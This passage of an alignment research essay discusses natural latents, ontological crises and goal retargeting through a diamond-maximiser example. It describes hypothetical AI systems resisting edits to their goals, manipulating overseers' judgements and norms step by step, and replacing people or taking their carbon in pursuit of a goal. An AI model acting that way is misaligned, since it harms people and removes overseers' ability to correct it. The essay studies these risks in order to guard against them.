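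The majority translates in only one direction, because knowing that most flips were heads doesn't reveal the bias. It also fails mediation, since even when the majority is known, a lopsided first batch still suggests a lopsided second one. The bias is closer to a natural latent, though not a perfect one. If Carol estimated it from each batch and rounded to the nearest tenth, her two answers would differ about 14% of the time. Longer batches would bring her answers closer together.

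### What the theorem does for diamonds

De Blanc assumed that two good models of the same reality must resemble each other, and natural latents give a condition under which they do. If Alice's model is an agent's old one and Bob's is its new one, the theorem shows when the agent can rebind its old goal to the new model. Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to science in the same way. A concept carries over to a later theory if the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, the concept was a natural latent over those parts, and the new theory fully explains how those parts are related.

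The agent in the diamond factory, which switched from modeling atoms to modeling whole crystals, fits this description well. Its old and new models make the same predictions about two pieces of one stone. The new model has to explain why both pieces scratch glass and conduct heat, so its variables must determine the material even if none of them is labeled "material".

But the theorem would also carry over a mistaken concept. The first half of the proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's variable, so it applies to anything an observer can work out from either piece. An observer can tell from either piece whether the stone is diamond, and also whether it belongs to the broader category "diamond or moissanite". An agent that had always counted moissanite as diamond could therefore carry its mistake into the new model intact. Each piece also reveals the stone's mix of isotopes, so the new model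 would represent the difference between carbon-12 and carbon-14 without indicating which of them the designers wanted.

The theorem also doesn't limit the length of the translation. It shows that Bob's variables determine Alice's, but the program that computes hers from his might be very long, as the researchers feared for the translator in the vault.

Agreement on observations is the most restrictive assumption, because agents often change their models after a prediction fails. For example, the models with four and five cells disagree about how long the corridor takes to cross. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows how badly the result can fail when predictions differ. One agent is almost certain that a channel copies a million-bit message perfectly, while another is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$,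 about one in $10^{15}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, tiny compared with a million, yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire message and the second agent's is empty.

A commenter doubted that this was a flaw, since a short paper reporting one decisive experiment can change how researchers model the whole brain. That seems right, and it means a small amount of evidence can also remove a concept that looked natural. For example, if someone thought a coin had about a 1 in 2^50 chance of being two-headed rather than fair, fifty heads in a row would make them think the two were about equally likely. An addition to the post proves that latents built by a particular method stay similar when predictions are similar, but calls the bound mediocre because it loosens as the number of variables grows.

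### Do separately trained networks agree?

Trained networks provide some evidence that different systems learn the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh and colleagues, as a sign that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. They add that engineers have successfully merged networks, and that researchers have found parts of networks that seem to stand for concepts people recognise. They infer that shared concepts are largely the default outcome.

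Their theory suggests why. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two parts of the world have in common, because any other variable that explains this also determines the natural latent. A system that has to predict one part from the other, but can store or transmit only a little information, should therefore tend to represent the natural latent. So should a system that has to cope with missing or damaged inputs, because a natural latent contains everything that can be learned equally well from either part alone.

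However, two networks can have very similar representations and still give very different scores to outcomes that a search finds. Researchers commonly measure similarity by giving both networks the same inputs, so the measurement covers only those inputs. For example, let $x$ and $z$ be two independent features of a stone, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among ordinary stones. One network scores stones by $x$ and the other by $x + 0.03z$, so their scores on ordinary stones have a correlation of 0.9995. Now suppose an agent can make stones with $x$ up to 5 or $z$ up to 1,000. The first network gives its highest score to a stone with $x = 5$. The second gives that stone 5 if its $z$ is 0, but it gives 30 to a stone with $x = 0$ and $z = 1{,}000$, which the first network scores at 0, the average for ordinary stones.

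Different networks can also learn the same mistake. The Go attacker trained to beat KataGo's convolutional network also won some games against a vision transformer it had never faced in training. Agreement between networks, even on unusual cases, is therefore weak evidence that a concept is the intended one.

### Concepts that refer back to the mind that uses them

Wentworth sees the natural abstraction hypothesis as his main disagreement with Yudkowsky. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right to reject it. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth would find a 99% chance of doom reasonable. A faithful translation of a human concept might then be too long to fit inside the system, so nobody could reliably give the system human values or even instructions. A system with the goal of keeping "humans" around would use its own concept of a human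 and replace people with whatever satisfied that concept with fewer resources.

Yudkowsky had earlier written that an AI's concepts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In a comment on Wentworth's post, he said he expects an AI to share some human concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised if it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects a poorer match for concepts about actions, and the poorest for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". A system that doesn't experience effort might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method worked on them, with no general notion of easiness. He considers human values and corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, heavily reflective.

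Commenters replied that a system needs such concepts to predict people, whether or not it uses them itself. A teacher who knows the correct answer to a sum can predict students' mistakes more easily, and a system that knew what people were trying to value might similarly be better at predicting what they say and do. The commenter who made this argument saw little reason for the system to adopt those values, but thought researchers who could read its model would benefit from finding them there.

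The concept of diamond falls mostly on the favourable side of Yudkowsky's distinction, because anyone who wants to predict which materials scratch others needs something like it. But whether the designers would accept carbon-14 in a diamond depends on their own minds, so an agent that shared the ordinary concept might still draw its boundary differently.

### Installing a concept as the goal

If an agent's model does contain the right concept, its designers might make that concept the goal directly, without relying on rewards to select it. Wentworth's "Just Retarget the Search" (2022) and Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) both propose that designers look inside a trained system, find the concept they want and set the system to pursue it. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the main difference is that Byrnes expects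 a system's beliefs and desires to be separate structures, while Wentworth expects one learned structure to contain both.

Byrnes explains his version with a person who hears someone they idolise call the moon awesome. That person may start to gaze at the moon, collect moon-themed trading cards and oppose any villain who plans to blow it up. In his simplified model of the brain, a thought consists of several concepts, each of which has a value $v_i$, and the value of the whole thought is a weighted average,

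$$V(\text{thought}) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i,$$

with weights $w_i$ that depend on what the person is paying attention to. Raising the value of "moon" makes every thought about the moon more attractive. In an AI system, the designers would find the activity that represents "human flourishing", give it a very high value, and perhaps set everything else to zero.

Such an agent would not want to fool itself, for much the same reason that Turner gave. It would use its present values, under which the real moon matters, to judge a plan to believe in a paper moon. But the trading-card example shows a weakness in this method. If designers used it to make an agent value diamonds, the thought of a card with a picture of a diamond would also become attractive, and cards are much easier to make than diamonds.

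Finding the right activity is difficult too. Byrnes suggests letting the system watch videos and recording what is active when someone says "human flourishing". The recording might capture the concept of a person saying those words instead of the concept of human flourishing. He would check by studying when the activity occurs and what it connects to. For diamonds, designers would have to distinguish the system's concept of diamond from its concept of what jewellers call diamond. The plan has one advantage over training on labels, because designers could compare the two concepts inside the model even if both fitted every label.

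Byrnes raises other problems without claiming to solve them. The system has to understand the concept before it can resist the edit. It will probably also need to value useful habits such as keeping its batteries charged, and might decide on reflection that it cares more about those. The plan for ontological crises is to hope for the best. When the associations that make up "human flourishing" no longer go together, the system will somehow decide what it cares about, and the designers will have no control over the result. In 2023 Byrnes called this the least bad plan he knew, and by 2025 he had become more pessimistic about it.

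### Three conditions

A concept that never departed from its intended meaning would remove that last problem. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says such a concept must be precise, both today and in every future the system could bring about; safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly; and useful enough to help society withstand other, uncontrolled AI systems. He does not think the search is obviously doomed, but he knows of no concept that meets all three conditions.

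Diamond is a reasonably precise concept, but making diamonds is neither a safe goal nor a useful one. An agent that cared only about diamonds would have reason to take people's carbon, and a planet of diamonds would not protect anyone. A narrow engineering goal, such as designing a better battery, might be both safer and useful, though a single-minded agent could still do harm while pursuing it.

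It is hard for a concept to stay precise in every possible future, because an agent can change the world the concept describes. Today "diamond" refers to a distinct group of stones partly because few stones are intermediate between diamond and amorphous carbon. An agent with the right factories could make a million intermediate materials, each slightly less crystalline than the one before, and the group would no longer have a clear boundary. Wentworth and Lorell define natural latents relative to a probability distribution over what the agents observe, so an agent that changes the world can also change which concepts are natural in it. Byrnes considers this a blind spot in some discussions of natural abstractions. People judging a new technology need an opinion about the world that would exist after its adoption, and that world may have different natural concepts.

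### Manipulation and free will

Many people would choose a more modest goal for an AI system than diamonds or flourishing, such as helping people and leaving them in charge. Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026) examines such goals. They all require distinguishing good counsel from manipulation, because a system could technically obey people while persuading them to adopt its own goals.

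Byrnes thinks people draw this distinction using a simple but false picture of the mind, in which a person's will causes actions and nothing causes the will. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone else presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will and say he manipulated the other person. But every desire has causes, such as the hormone an empty stomach releases. The better a system can predict a person, the less it needs the idea of an uncaused will. "Manipulation" would then lose its meaning much as "caloric" did, and the system would face an ontological crisis over a concept its designers relied on for safety.

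Byrnes looked for a better definition and found problems with each candidate. One would compare what people want with what they would have wanted if the system had done nothing, but true information changes what people want too. Another would require the system not to care what people end up wanting, but explaining something difficult means caring whether the listener understands it, and new understanding often changes desires. A third defines an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means. By that standard, a person whom a system had brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still be an agent if they then devised a clever plan for making paperclips. His current guess is that manipulation, empowerment and corrigibility have no precise definition that would help with alignment.

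People use these confused concepts and still manage to help each other. Byrnes compares them to the feeling that the moon follows you as you walk at night. The feeling implies that the moon is much closer than it is, but someone who has it could still plan a lunar mission, because they would use physics for the calculations. He finds this worrying for AI, because a system that was good at modelling people would likewise plan with its better model and set aside the confused one, along with the concept of manipulation. People who become skilled at influencing others also tend to describe what they do as leadership or inspiration.

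Wentworth replied in the comments that some precise concept of this kind probably exists. He expects a general problem-solver to divide problems into subproblems and assign each to a part of itself. A part assigned to dry a sweater could do so faster by taking over the part responsible for looking nice that evening, but a mind whose parts did this constantly would accomplish little. Capable minds must therefore have some way of keeping their parts from overriding each other, and he guesses that many would arrive at the same one. He acknowledged that the argument doesn't show concretely what the concept is.

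Byrnes answered that people don't divide their minds in that way, and keep the larger goal in mind while they work on part of it. Wentworth pointed out that they often lose sight of it. Another commenter thought the puzzle remained either way, since someone planning to buy food doesn't consider making themselves vomit so they'll be hungrier and buy more. But even if Wentworth is right, the parts of one mind serve a goal that the whole mind already has. Byrnes argues that an agent set on making paperclips has a straightforward reason to protect that goal from change. People are still working out what they want, so they need some kinds of influence and not others. A rule for protecting settled goals would not distinguish the kinds they need from the kinds they don't.

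### Letting the concept change

If designers can't be certain that a suitable concept will survive, they could instead specify how the agent should revise the one it has. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this problem concept extrapolation, and uses "model splintering" for cases where features that went together in an old model no longer do in a new one. In the designers' tray, sparkle, hardness and a carbon lattice always occurred together, but moissanite has only some of these features. An agent that noticed this could keep a candidate concept for each feature, then ask which one its designers meant or make only stones that satisfy them all. The algorithm mentioned earlier for the CoinRun game is an attempt at this kind of extrapolation.

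Requiring a stone to satisfy every candidate is safe, because ordinary diamonds do. With a concept like "human flourishing", the same requirement could prevent changes that people would welcome. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* gives the example of people who want to alter their own bodies until they are no longer quite human. A system attached to the original concept might stop them, since "transhuman flourishing" matches it poorly. Whether it should stop them is a question about what people value, and it can't be settled from their old examples.

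The agent's goal could therefore refer to people's judgement instead of a fixed concept. In the simplest version, this is their current judgement. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes a system that learns which interactions people consider good and keeps to those, so that it avoids manipulation without having to define it. Byrnes worries that people's judgements can shift gradually. If the system also pursued a particular outcome, it could move social norms towards that outcome in steps that people accepted at the time. A diamond maximiser could similarly get its designers to accept each intermediate material as close enough to the last, until they were approving amorphous carbon.

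The designers could prevent this by fixing their judgement as it was on the first day, but then they could not correct it when they learned more. Alternatively, the goal could refer to what they would conclude after unlimited time to think in good conditions. Byrnes considers defining manipulation this way, so that a system counsels people if it moves them towards those conclusions and manipulates them if it moves them away. He asks whether someone with infinite time would go mad, how many people would end up with true beliefs, and whether such a system would accept correction in the meantime. He also has no idea what training would produce such an abstract motive.

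Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a well-known goal of this type. It is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. In his 2023 plan, Byrnes decided against making it the AI's goal because he could not picture what would count as an instance of it. The closest matches in his own mind are philosophical blog posts and thought experiments, so a system that pursued whatever matched the concept might have very little to guide it.

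For diamonds, a goal that deferred to the designers' reflection would at least cover the right cases, since the intended concept already includes their considered verdicts. It could also survive a change of physics, because the designers could think about carbon-14 in whatever terms the new theory used. But the agent's concepts of a designer, careful thought and undue influence would have to survive the same change. Yudkowsky expects concepts that depend on human minds to match worst, and Byrnes thinks the idea of undue influence rests on a mistake.

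Defining the goal by a concrete procedure would make this easier. For example, the goal might refer to the verdict five named people would write after a year in a building with a good library and no contact with the agent. What they would write is mostly a question about the physical world, so a new model is more likely to be able to express it. The designers would still have to decide whether a year was long enough, which books to include, and what the agent should do if the five disagreed.
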